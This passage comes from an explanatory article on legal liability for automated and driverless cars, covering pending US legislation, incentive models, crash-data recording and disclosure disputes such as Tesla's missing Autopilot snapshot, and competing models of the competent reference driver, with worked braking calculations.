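The United States has no federal equivalent, and Changing Lanes says there is no realistic prospect of a federal law on liability for automated vehicles.

The SELF DRIVE Act, the leading bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that their system is safe enough, and would stop states from banning the sale of a system that has one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), the version Representative Gus Bilirakis put forward in February, would leave insurance and traffic law to the states. Complying with it "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", so a pedestrian could still bring the same claims as now, with the same burden of proof.

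A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10, and FastDemocracy's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) still listed no later action in early June. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had helped write an earlier draft, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill. She and the Republican Bob Latta had introduced similar bills in 2017, 2020 and 2021, all of which failed.

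In May, another House committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill that includes safety rules for driverless trucks. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) wrote in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that leaders of the committee handling the SELF DRIVE Act hoped to add that act to the final transport package, but the two parties had not agreed on it. The transport bill was still not law in mid-November. Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the House transportation committee after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, has said he won't start from scratch, according to Wilson (2026) in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*.

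Some members of Congress want to make lawsuits harder to win. In August, Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Senate's *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), which would prevent people from suing a manufacturer under common law for failing to exceed federal safety standards. Representative Brian Mast proposed the same change in May, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026). If Congress passed this change along with a federal standard that required little more than a safety case, a manufacturer might argue that preparing a safety case protected it from many claims about its design. Victims would then find it harder to sue and would have no compensation scheme instead.

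States could act on their own. Texas has a new permit system for driverless vehicles under SB 2807, which was due to take full effect on May 28, 2026. According to Changing Lanes, companies must certify, among other things, that they have insurance or can cover losses themselves, that their vehicles carry a recording device, and that emergency workers have a plan for dealing with the vehicles. They don't have to accept liability for crashes. The article argues that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles could require this without new legislation, and that the expiry of Tesla's transitional permit in August would be a good time to do so. The insurance requirement makes it more likely that there will be money to pay a Texas victim, but she still has to prove her claim to get it.

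### How other drivers might respond

If automated cars become very cautious and their manufacturers pay for most crashes, other people may take less care around them. Di and colleagues studied this with game theory, the mathematics of how people choose when the result depends on what others choose. Their model divides losses by comparative negligence rather than under a no-fault scheme, but the lawmaker in the model can put more or less of the burden on automated cars.

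The model has three kinds of player. The lawmaker first sets a standard of care for human drivers and another for automated cars. A single manufacturer then decides how much to spend on sensors, which determines how carefully its cars drive. Finally, each human driver decides how attentive to be when meeting an automated car, weighing the effort this takes against her share of the expected crash losses. Crashes become less likely and less severe when either side takes more care.

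The driver's share of the losses is:

driver's share = (S₁ ÷ C₁) ÷ (S₁ ÷ C₁ + S₂ ÷ C₂)

S₁ is the standard set for the human driver, C₁ is the care she actually takes, and S₂ and C₂ are the same quantities for the automated car. Suppose both standards are 1, the human's care is 1 and the car's care is 3. The human bears 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or 75% of the losses. If the lawmaker doubles the standard for automated cars, her share falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3), or 60%, even though neither has driven differently.

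With equal standards, human drivers take less and less care around automated cars until automated cars make up about 70% of traffic. The manufacturer faces more crash losses as its fleet grows, so it buys better sensors, and human drivers respond to the safer cars by taking less care. Above 70%, the manufacturer spends a little less on sensors and human drivers become slightly more careful again. The overall crash rate still falls as automated cars spread, so human carelessness reduces the safety benefit but doesn't cancel it.

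In the model, the lawmaker minimizes the total cost of crashes and precautions by being stricter with human drivers while they are the majority, and stricter with automated cars once they make up more than half of traffic.

The model comes closest to strict liability when the standard for automated cars is five times the standard for human drivers. Human drivers then take little care, no matter how many automated cars there are. But when the researchers also assume that crashes deter people from buying automated cars, this rule leads to fewer crashes than the other rules they compare. The manufacturer makes its cars drive very carefully and more people buy them, which together outweigh the worse human driving.

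These results show how the incentives could work, but not how large the effects would be on real roads. The researchers chose some of the numbers so that the model would have a single solution, and they assumed that drivers always know when they face an automated car. Their check against real data is also weak. They estimated the human crash rate from 69 crashes in 8,295 incidents and reported it as 0.08, when it is about 0.008. They compared it with Waymo's 25 collisions in 9,359 disengagements, but a disengagement, in which a human takes over from the system, isn't the same kind of event as an incident in the human data.

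Real drivers also have reasons to be careful that have little to do with liability, such as not wanting to be hurt. A pedestrian who steps into the road risks much more than a reduced insurance payment. If she becomes bolder around driverless cars, it will probably be because she expects them to stop. The British and German schemes still reduce payments to careless victims, which preserves some financial incentive to be careful. But this also lets the insurer argue about how the pedestrian crossed the road, which could delay the payment the schemes were meant to speed up.

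### Whether liability would delay safer cars

Gary Marchant, a law professor, and Rachel Lindor argued in 2012 that the liability system could hold back automated vehicles. According to Changing Lanes' summary, they worried that strict liability for manufacturers could leave smaller companies unable to insure their cars, protect the largest companies from competition and delay a technology that saves lives.

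A manufacturer's liability costs can rise even when its cars make the roads safer. Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, point out that an automated car can avoid so many kinds of crash that a lawyer can nearly always argue it should have avoided the one in dispute. In San Francisco in 2017, a motorcyclist collided with a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt owned by General Motors (GM). The police blamed only the motorcyclist in their report, but he sued and GM settled. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken his case if the car had been an ordinary one.

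Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes costing $100,000 each, and manufacturers pay 2% of the losses. Automated cars then replace those drivers and have only 300 crashes, but manufacturers pay all the losses from these crashes.

| | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,000 | 300 |
| Total losses | $100 million | $30 million |
| Manufacturers pay | $2 million | $30 million |
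| Everyone else pays | $98 million | Nothing |

Society saves $70 million, but the manufacturers' costs are 15 times higher. If manufacturers couldn't pass these costs on, some might reasonably decide not to sell the safer cars.

Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who writes about self-driving cars, thinks manufacturers will pass on the cost of crashes. His *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident* argues that car buyers and drivers as a group pay for crashes under any rule, through either insurance premiums or the price of the car. In the example, buyers would pay $28 million more for their cars and stop paying for $98 million of losses in other ways. Templeton admits that buyers may still refuse a $30,000 car that includes insurance and choose a $25,000 car that costs $800 a year to insure, even though the first is cheaper after a little more than six years. He suggests that manufacturers charge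 by the year or by the mile instead.

This is a good answer to the claim that liability must make safer cars unaffordable, but Templeton goes too far when he says the same people always pay. A pedestrian who can't prove fault now bears much of the loss herself, and a no-fault scheme would move that loss to the people who buy or ride in the cars. Templeton also recognises that the total could rise if juries award more against rich companies, or if people hurt in single-car crashes, who often have nobody to sue today, start claiming from the manufacturer.

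Bryant Walker Smith responds to the fear of delay with a historical example. In 1993, the accepted view was that advanced vehicle controls such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, would be uninsurable unless legislatures limited liability. Changing Lanes recounts that carmakers nevertheless sold these systems widely over the next 25 years. The example is reassuring about ordinary liability law, but it is weaker evidence about a no-fault scheme. A person using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and pays for most crashes, so carmakers never had to cover all the losses.

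American vaccine makers are a less comfortable precedent. Lawsuits drove several of them out of the market in the 1980s, and Congress responded in 1986 by creating a no-fault fund financed by a tax on each dose. Liability can therefore drive useful products off the market, but in that case no-fault compensation was part of the solution, because what the companies needed most was a predictable cost.

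Changing Lanes makes a similar argument about automated cars. A company that knows in advance it will pay for every crash can insure against that cost, whereas no small company can plan for a verdict like the one in *Benavides*. However, even if a company accepted all the liability, juries would still decide how much it paid and could still add punitive damages, unless the law also limited awards, as Germany limits the keeper's liability.

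Small companies would be at a disadvantage even with limits. Suppose one driverless car in 1,000 causes a $10 million injury each year. A company with 10,000 cars can expect about ten such injuries and set aside $100 million, or $10,000 per car. A company with 100 cars has the same average cost per car, but it will usually go years without a claim and then face one that could bankrupt it. It therefore needs an insurer, which will have little driving history for judging whether the company's cars are as safe as its rival's. The insurer will probably charge more than $10,000 per car to cover that uncertainty, and the higher price would be justified if the company's software really is worse.

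## What crash data show and who controls them

All four views depend on knowing what happened in the seconds before a crash. Even under Britain's insurance scheme, which applies whether or not anyone was careless, the pedestrian must show that the car was driving itself. A witness on the sidewalk can't see whether the automation is on, and the person in the driver's seat may not remember or may have a reason to lie. The best evidence is usually inside the car, often in a form that only the manufacturer can read.

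### What the car records

Nearly all new American cars have an event data recorder. It continuously overwrites a few seconds of data on speed, braking and throttle, and saves them when an airbag goes off or the car gets a hard enough jolt. Since 2012, federal rules have required these recorders to cover the five seconds before a crash, with two readings a second. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 10 meters between readings, so investigators can't tell exactly where the driver began to brake.

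Federal researchers found that five seconds of data before a crash was often too little to explain crashes at junctions or cars leaving the road. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, but phases this in between September 2028 and September 2031. Carmakers had asked for more time because they need extra memory and enough backup power to save the data if the crash cuts the electricity. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay and said the change needed only minor software work and a little more memory.

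The American rule doesn't require the recorder to record whether a person or the automation was driving. The UN rules for automated cars require this through a separate "data storage system for automated driving", which logs when the automation switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. UN News (2026) reported that a new UN regulation requires such a recorder in every vehicle with an automated driving system. The working group on the recorder also agreed that it should save camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations.

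An automated car's own driving logs can include video, radar and lidar (laser distance measurements), along with how the software classified each object, the path it predicted for the object and the braking commands it sent. Investigators used logs like these to list each of the Uber car's mistaken classifications of Elaine Herzberg. A driverless taxi also has remote-assistance logs, which can show when an assistant connected and what advice they gave. Cowan tells injury lawyers to demand immediately that the company preserve both kinds of log.

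Investigators still look for physical traces. The Royal Society's *Forensic Collision Investigation*, a guide for courts, covers evidence from the scene, such as tire marks, and from the vehicles and the people in them. These traces are less precise than a good log, but the police can collect them without the company's help.

### Reconstructing the crash

Investigators first need to align the clocks of the car, a phone and a shop's security camera, for example, which may disagree by several seconds. They look for an event that appears in every record, usually the impact, and time other events relative to it. Kushner (2026) reported in *Paint It Black* that the Tesla's infotainment logs from Key Largo showed George McGee's call to American Airlines ending two seconds after the crash. An uncorrected error of three seconds could have made it look as if he had hung up before the crash.

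They then establish who was in control, which involves more than checking whether the automation was on at impact. Suppose a log shows that it switched off 0.8 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian at 20 meters per second, or about 45 miles an hour. In that time the car covered:

0.8 × 20 = 16 meters

If it brakes at 7 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, the distance it needs to stop is:

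20² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 meters

Even a driver who braked the instant the automation switched off would have hit her at about 30 miles an hour. A real driver would probably have spent the whole 0.8 seconds before impact reacting. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, he would have needed another 30 meters to stop, or 59 in total, so he had to notice the danger about three seconds before the car reached her, when the automation was still on. The company can therefore truthfully say that its system was off at impact without this putting the blame on the driver.

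The log doesn't prove that the company is at fault either. With a Level 2 system, the driver should have been watching the road during those three seconds. Investigators also need to know why the automation switched off, because software disengaging on its own is very different from a driver grabbing the wheel and swerving into someone.

In the Key Largo crash, Autopilot disengaged only in the final seconds. Kushner reports that the car gave its last alert 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 miles an hour, a car travels about 46 meters in that time, but it needs about 55 meters to stop under hard braking.

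Federal crash reporting takes account of this problem. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash counts as involving automation if the system was on, or someone tried and failed to switch it on, at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) keeps the 30-second limit to allow for handover time and "mode confusion", when a driver is mistaken about what the car is doing. The rule decides only which crashes companies must report. It would include a crash in which a driver switched the automation off, drove normally for 25 seconds and then ran a red light, even though the automation probably didn't contribute to the crash.

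Investigators next determine speeds and positions. A car usually measures its speed from the rotation of its wheels, so the reading can be too low if the wheels lock and slide. Investigators can check it against video and tire marks. The pedestrian carries no recorder, so they have to work out her path from camera footage or from where she came to rest.

Finally, crash data show what the system perceived. In *Benavides*, the jury watched a video that combined the camera footage with the software's markings. It showed the Tesla detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, according to Thadani and Siddiqui in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*. At 62 miles an hour, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The two sides drew different conclusions from the video, which could both be right. Tesla's lawyer said it proved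 that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him.

The plaintiffs also said that radar data showed the car had detected the parked Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. If the car had braked hard at 170 feet, it would still have hit the Tahoe at about 15 miles an hour, but at 350 feet it could have stopped well short of it. But a radar reading doesn't show that the software recognised the Tahoe as something to brake for, and McGee was pressing the accelerator.

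### Estimating a speed from the traces

When there is no reliable log, investigators can estimate a car's speed from its skid marks. If it skids to a stop, the formula is:

speed = √(2 × friction × gravity × length of skid)

Suppose a car skids 25 meters to a stop. It was going about 33 miles an hour when the skid began if the road was worn asphalt with a friction value of 0.45, or about 50 if it was new concrete with a value of 1.0. If the speed limit was 40, the investigator's choice of friction value may determine whether the driver is found to have been speeding.

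Gary Davis, an engineer at the University of Minnesota, uses Bayesian statistics to represent this uncertainty. He starts by assigning probabilities to a range of possible speeds, which together are called the prior. He then calculates how likely the physical traces would be at each speed and uses this to update the probabilities. The result, called the posterior, is a set of probabilities instead of a single speed.

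This simplified example uses invented numbers and only three possible speeds. An investigator has measured a skid mark and the distance the car threw the pedestrian.

| Speed | Prior | Chance of this skid mark at that speed | Probability after the skid mark | Chance of this throw distance at that speed | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 33% | 0.1 | 17% | 0.1 | 7% |
| 40 mph | 33% | 0.3 | 50% | 0.2 | 40% |
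| 50 mph | 33% | 0.2 | 33% | 0.4 | 53% |

The investigator multiplies each speed's old probability by the chance of the evidence at that speed, then scales the results to add up to 100%. With the skid mark alone, the probability that the driver was above a 40 mph limit is 33%. Adding the throw distance raises it to 53%. A lawyer who reported only the most likely speed would say 40 mph based on the skid mark and 50 mph based on both pieces of evidence, and the jury wouldn't learn how uncertain either figure was.

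Davis (2001), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, applied the full method to eight real collisions with pedestrians on roads with a 60 km/h speed limit. His prior treated every speed from 5 to 50 meters per second as equally likely. He also allowed for uncertainty about the friction, the driver's reaction time and the car's distance when the driver noticed the danger. He took the link between speed and throw distance from 55 crash tests with dummies. After updating the model with the measurements from each crash, he set the car's speed to the limit, kept everything else the same and calculated the chance that it would have stopped in time.

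In one collision, the driver was 90% likely to have been speeding, and obeying the limit would have had a 76% chance of preventing the crash. In another, the figures were 71% and 45%, so the driver was probably speeding, but the crash would probably have happened even at the speed limit. Adding up the chances of prevention for all eight collisions gave an expected 3.8 crashes prevented. Two conventional calculations, which used a single value for each unknown, gave three and one.

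In *Sample-based bayesian accident reconstruction*, the speeds measured in crash tests nearly always fell within the method's 95% ranges. Investigators can also check one trace against another by estimating the speed from the skid mark and seeing whether that speed predicts the throw distance. A bad mismatch suggests that one of their assumptions is wrong.

However, the answer depends on the ranges the investigator starts with, and the other side's expert can argue for different ones. Davis's model also covers only frontal collisions in which the driver braked before impact. With an automated car, the log will often show the car's speed, so the method is more useful for estimating what the log leaves out, such as how fast the pedestrian was walking before she came into the cameras' view.

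### The missing data in Benavides

The Autopilot data from the Key Largo crash almost didn't reach the jury. After a crash, a Tesla packages this data into a "snapshot" and sends it to the company. Thadani and Siddiqui reported that McGee's car did this within moments. Tesla's servers confirmed receiving the file, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which is standard practice.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center. Kushner reports that the technician who tried to download the data had no training in forensic recovery and told the investigator the file was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched the computer on, but Tesla withdrew this account after finding evidence against it. An expert for the plaintiffs said that switching the computer on could start automatic processes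 that put the data at risk.

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. Tesla said it had searched its servers using the identification numbers for the computer and the trip, found no snapshot and concluded that the car had never sent one. In 2024, the plaintiffs got the computer from the Highway Patrol and had their experts examine it. One of them, a hacker known online as greentheonly, found the snapshot in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had the data all along.

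The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Bloom to decide the case in their favour without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proven. She refused in April 2025 because there wasn't enough evidence that Tesla had acted deliberately, and because the plaintiffs already had the data with three months left before the trial. But she found that Tesla's "negligent failure" to locate the snapshot had made them spend extra time and money, and she ordered the company to pay their costs of obtaining and testing it.

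A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the snapshot, most likely by accident along with a large batch of other files. This is hard to reconcile with Tesla's admission that it had the data all along. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and told the jury it would never have hidden a video that showed McGee had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyers still think Tesla acted intentionally.

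The plaintiffs couldn't prove Tesla wrong until they had the car's computer, which the police happened to have kept for five years. Greentheonly says he couldn't extract the data from a new Tesla today because the company has tightened its controls. Tighter controls can also protect owners from thieves and make evidence harder to tamper with.

Another Florida judge took a harsher view of Tesla in a different case, over test records rather than crash logs. In October 2025, he found that the company had deliberately disregarded two orders to hand them over (CleanTechnica, 2025). Tesla denied withholding anything intentionally and blamed copying errors and misunderstandings. A second judge later recommended letting Tesla continue to defend the case, according to flyingpenguin's *Liar, Liar, Underbody on Fire*, a blog post very hostile to the company. In a Texas case, however, lawyers for five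 police officers injured in a crash alleged that Tesla had probably deleted Autopilot data, but later told Kushner's publisher that it hadn't.

### What companies must report

The public learns about many crashes through NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and most recently amended in April 2025, effective that June. Companies must report a crash involving Level 2 driver assistance or an automated driving system within five days if someone dies or goes to the hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag goes off. For automated driving systems, they must also report a crash within five days if a vehicle needs towing, and report many less serious crashes monthly.

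In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring crash reports that it considered unnecessary. A company generally no longer has to report a crash in which another car bumps into its stationary robotaxi, if nobody is hurt and the damage is less than $1,000. NHTSA expects about 9,000 new crash reports a year and plans to turn the reporting order into a permanent regulation.

The reports are only a starting point for an investigation. A company must file one even if it has heard only an allegation, so early reports may be wrong. NHTSA rejected calls for independent verification because verification would delay the reports and add to the companies' work. Instead, the agency compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints, and can demand more information.

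Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. They must mark the specific information and explain why it should be protected. NHTSA still receives the full report, but it can't give the public or state governments any information protected as a business secret.

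By mid-March 2026, Tesla had reported 15 crashes involving its robotaxis and had redacted the full written account of each, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, which says no other major operator does this. Without these accounts, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a robotaxi hit another car or was hit while waiting at a light. Musk has said that the driverless service has caused no accidents or injuries, but the public can't check his claim against the accounts.

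### Trade secrets and court orders

Companies have some good reasons for keeping crash data confidential. Competitors can learn from detailed logs how the software, which may have cost billions of dollars to develop, recognises objects and plans its route. Cowan points out that Waymo has more than 100 patents but that its patent filings leave out information relevant to lawsuits. Footage can also show the faces of passengers and passers-by. A company may also worry that newspapers will repeat a hurried first report that turns out to be wrong.

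These are good reasons to remove a few technical details or blur a face, but not to hide which car hit which. NHTSA tells companies to keep their requests narrow. Most of the other facts in a crash report are already available from the police.

In a lawsuit, the usual compromise is a protective order. The company gives its logs to the claimant's lawyers and experts, who may use them in the case but not publish them or pass them to competitors. Cowan accepts that claimants will need such orders in cases against Waymo, but advises lawyers to resist broad wording and argues that a company can't use trade secrets to withhold information central to liability. Even after one victim gets the evidence she needs, a protective order can keep it from the next person injured by the same fault, who may have to fight for it too.

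Access also depends on the kind of recorder. In the United States, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, so an injured pedestrian generally needs the owner's consent or a court order. European rules require carmakers to make these data available through a standard interface and protect them from tampering, according to EUR-Lex. In May 2026, the working group was still planning its guidance on what "readily accessible" data means for the new UN recorder, which logs who was in control, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reported.

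## Whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash

Crash data can show that a car braked 1.2 seconds after a pedestrian stepped into the road, but not whether a competent driver would have braked sooner. To judge that, a court has to imagine a competent driver in the same place with the same view and work out how the encounter would have ended. The court's conclusion is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if one thing had been different.

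Fault often depends on how a competent driver would have acted, because that comparison is relevant to both carelessness and causation. If a competent driver would have braked sooner for a pedestrian, the actual driver was probably careless. If braking sooner would also have prevented the pedestrian's injuries, the carelessness caused them.

To judge an inattentive human supervisor, lawyers need to know whether a competent driver would have avoided the crash. They would also need to know this to judge a company whose software was driving, under the computer-driver duty that Widen and Koopman propose.

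### A pedestrian 40 meters ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 17 meters per second (38 miles an hour) when a pedestrian appears 40 meters ahead. On a dry road it can brake at 7 meters per second squared, so once the brakes are on it needs this distance to stop:

17² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 20.6 meters

That leaves 19.4 meters for the driver to notice her and react. At 17 meters per second, the car covers that distance in 1.14 seconds, so the driver must react faster than that to stop before hitting her.

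Reaction times vary, and a few people are very slow. A lognormal distribution, a bell curve with its upper end stretched out, describes this pattern fairly well. In this example the median reaction time is 1.0 second and the spread, called sigma, is 0.3, which means that about two thirds of drivers react in 0.74 to 1.35 seconds. The share who react within 1.14 seconds is:

Φ(ln 1.14 ÷ 0.3) = Φ(0.43) ≈ 67%

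Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. About two thirds of drivers would stop in time, and the rest would hit her at very different speeds. Someone who took 1.2 seconds to react would hit her at about 8 miles an hour, and someone who took 1.5 seconds at about 21. A competent driver who couldn't have avoided the crash might still have made it much less serious.

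The result depends heavily on the inputs.

| Assumptions | Longest reaction time that avoids her | Drivers who stop |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.14 seconds | 67% |
| Car travelling at 15 m/s (34 mph) | 1.60 seconds | 94% |
| Braking at 6 m/s² | 0.94 seconds | 41% |
| Pedestrian appears at 35 meters | 0.84 seconds | 29% |

If an expert assumes slightly weaker brakes, the answer to whether most drivers would have avoided the crash can change from yes to no. If the drivers were going about 4 miles an hour slower, nearly all of them could stop.

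If the person at the wheel was on his phone, the 67% is useful evidence of causation. Even if we know nothing else about him, we can say he would probably have stopped if he had been watching, and that could be enough for a civil jury.

The figure is harder to use against an automated car that was monitoring the road and took 1.2 seconds to brake. About 73% of the drivers in the example would have reacted faster. But half of all attentive drivers are slower than the median, and they are not all careless under the law. A competent driver would have avoided the pedestrian by reacting in 1.0 second but not in 1.2 seconds, and negligence law doesn't specify which reaction time to use.

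### Choosing the reference driver

To judge whether a competent driver would have avoided a crash, engineers specify a reference driver in advance. Waymo calls its version NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a sober person who never looks away from the danger, a higher standard than the average driver meets.

The hard part is deciding when the reaction time starts. A pedestrian may stand in plain view on the sidewalk for ten seconds without giving drivers a reason to brake. Waymo's researchers therefore time the response from surprise, the point at which events stop matching what the driver expected. Surprise comes almost at once when someone leaps into the road. When a car ahead slows gently, a driver needs longer to realise that anything is wrong, so the model allows a later response.

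In 2022, Waymo tested NIEON, its model of an attentive driver, on computer reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes in Arizona. The researchers replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake, first with NIEON and then with Waymo's software. NIEON avoided 10 of the crashes (62.5%) and the software avoided 12 (75%). Because the difference is only two crashes, the test is weak evidence that the software beats an attentive person, but it is stronger evidence that paying attention would have saved many of the people who died.

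UN Regulation No. 157 compares a Level 3 car with a "careful and competent" driver. Britain's 2024 Act uses the same words, which come from British traffic law. Under that law, a person commits careless driving if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and magistrates or jurors decide what that standard required on the road in question.

Engineers who test driving software need a numerical standard rather than a jury's judgment. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes several models that represent the careful and competent driver mathematically. One of them, the fuzzy safety model, assumes a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and can brake at up to 6 meters per second squared.

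"Fuzzy" here means that danger comes in degrees. A cruder model would do nothing until the gap to the next car became unsafe and then brake as hard as possible. The fuzzy model uses two scores between 0 and 1. The caution score rises as it becomes harder to stop comfortably if the car in front brakes hard. The emergency score rises as a collision becomes imminent at the cars' current speeds and braking. The braking, in meters per second squared, is then:

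- 4 × the caution score, if the emergency score is zero
- 4 + 2 × the emergency score, if it is above zero

A caution score of 0.5 by itself produces gentle braking of 2, while an emergency score of 0.5 produces firm braking of 5. The model increases braking gradually, taking about half a second to reach 6.

The model's designers had in mind cars following or cutting in front of other cars, but it can also be applied to the pedestrian example. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and then gradually brakes harder, up to 6 meters per second squared, needs 40.8 meters to stop from 17 meters per second. He would hit the pedestrian at about 7 miles an hour. He reacts faster than five in six drivers in the example, yet two thirds of all the drivers in that example would have stopped in time, because the first calculation gave them stronger brakes that worked instantly. A company could therefore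 call the same crash avoidable or unavoidable depending on which model it chose.

### The child in Santa Monica

A collision outside a school in Santa Monica, California, showed another problem with these comparisons. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a line of five vehicles waiting in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

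The Waymo braked from 17 miles an hour and struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reported that first responders examined her with a parent present.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed the car to under 6 miles an hour before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The statement doesn't name the model, but the description fits NIEON. If the figures are right, the difference mattered a great deal, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 miles an hour as at 6.

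The obvious objection to Waymo's comparison is that a careful driver would have been going more slowly, because it was drop-off time at an elementary school and a child might appear from a line of stopped cars. Waymo's hypothetical human is already travelling at 17 miles an hour when the girl steps out, so the comparison covers the driver's reactions but not the choice of speed.

Waymo's own figures give a rough idea of how much speed mattered. Over a given distance, a given rate of braking takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed. The Waymo's braking took off at least:

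17² − 6² = 253

At 15 miles an hour, the square of the speed is only 225, so the car would have stopped before reaching her if it had started braking at the same place.

The attentive human brakes later, which reduces the square of the speed by only 17² − 14² = 93. Starting from 10 miles an hour, that leaves 100 − 93 = 7, and the square root of 7 is about 2.6. If she had appeared at the same distance and the brakes had worked equally well, a person who had slowed to 10 miles an hour would therefore have hit her at less than 3 miles an hour, despite reacting more slowly than the software. Waymo's claim about reactions and the critics' claim about speed can both be true.

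It is debatable whether 17 mph was too fast. NTSB investigators found that the limit at the spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, which is 1.6 seconds of travel at 17 mph. The preliminary report doesn't give the car's speed inside that zone.

NHTSA opened a defect investigation on January 28, within days of the crash. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency said it would investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how Waymo's software is meant to behave around schools, including whether it obeys speed limits. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB's report, released on March 3, does not give a probable cause.

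The same weakness affects any reference driver that takes over only once the danger appears, because much of competent driving happens before then. Koopman criticised the Cruise robotaxi partly for accelerating towards a woman in a crosswalk, seconds before human reaction times became relevant.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to write down what every road user must do and hold responsible whoever fails to do it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) at Mobileye, a company that makes driver assistance systems, proposed such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They call the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and present them as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care.

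"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" starts from common-sense rules. Drivers should not hit the car in front or cut in recklessly. They should be careful where they can't see well, and should avoid a crash if they can do so without causing another. Right of way is "given, not taken", so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two vehicles are closer than a calculated safe distance both lengthwise and sideways. Each driver must then make a "proper response", usually braking at no less than a set rate after a set response time. A driver who doesn't is responsible for any crash that follows. If the rear car brakes properly and the front car rolls backwards down a hill into it, the front car's driver is responsible, even though people usually blame the driver behind.

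For two cars travelling in the same direction, the safe distance is:

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² ÷ (2 b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 b_max)

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ is the rear car's response time
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b_min is the least the rear car will then brake
- b_max is the most the front car will brake

The formula describes the worst case the rules allow. The front car brakes at b_max while the rear car is still speeding up, and the rear car then brakes at only b_min. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

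Take two cars at 20 meters per second (45 miles an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, minimum braking of 4 and maximum braking of 8:

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 meters

The rear car covers 10.25 meters while responding and another 55.1 while braking. The front car needs 25 meters to stop, so the rear car has to start about 40 meters behind it to avoid a crash, or two seconds at that speed. A driver who keeps this distance and responds properly can't hit the front car unless it brakes harder than 8 m/s² or reverses. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues also prove that if everyone on the road follows the rules, nobody crashes.

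### Where the rules run into trouble

The safe distance depends on braking values that someone has to choose. If the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 meters per second squared instead of 4, the distance falls from 40 meters to 22. If it brakes at 4 but is driven by a human with a response time of 1.5 seconds, the distance rises to 73 meters. Assuming that the front car can brake very hard makes crashes less likely but requires gaps too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set the values, in which case regulators would also be deciding in advance who is responsible for many crashes.

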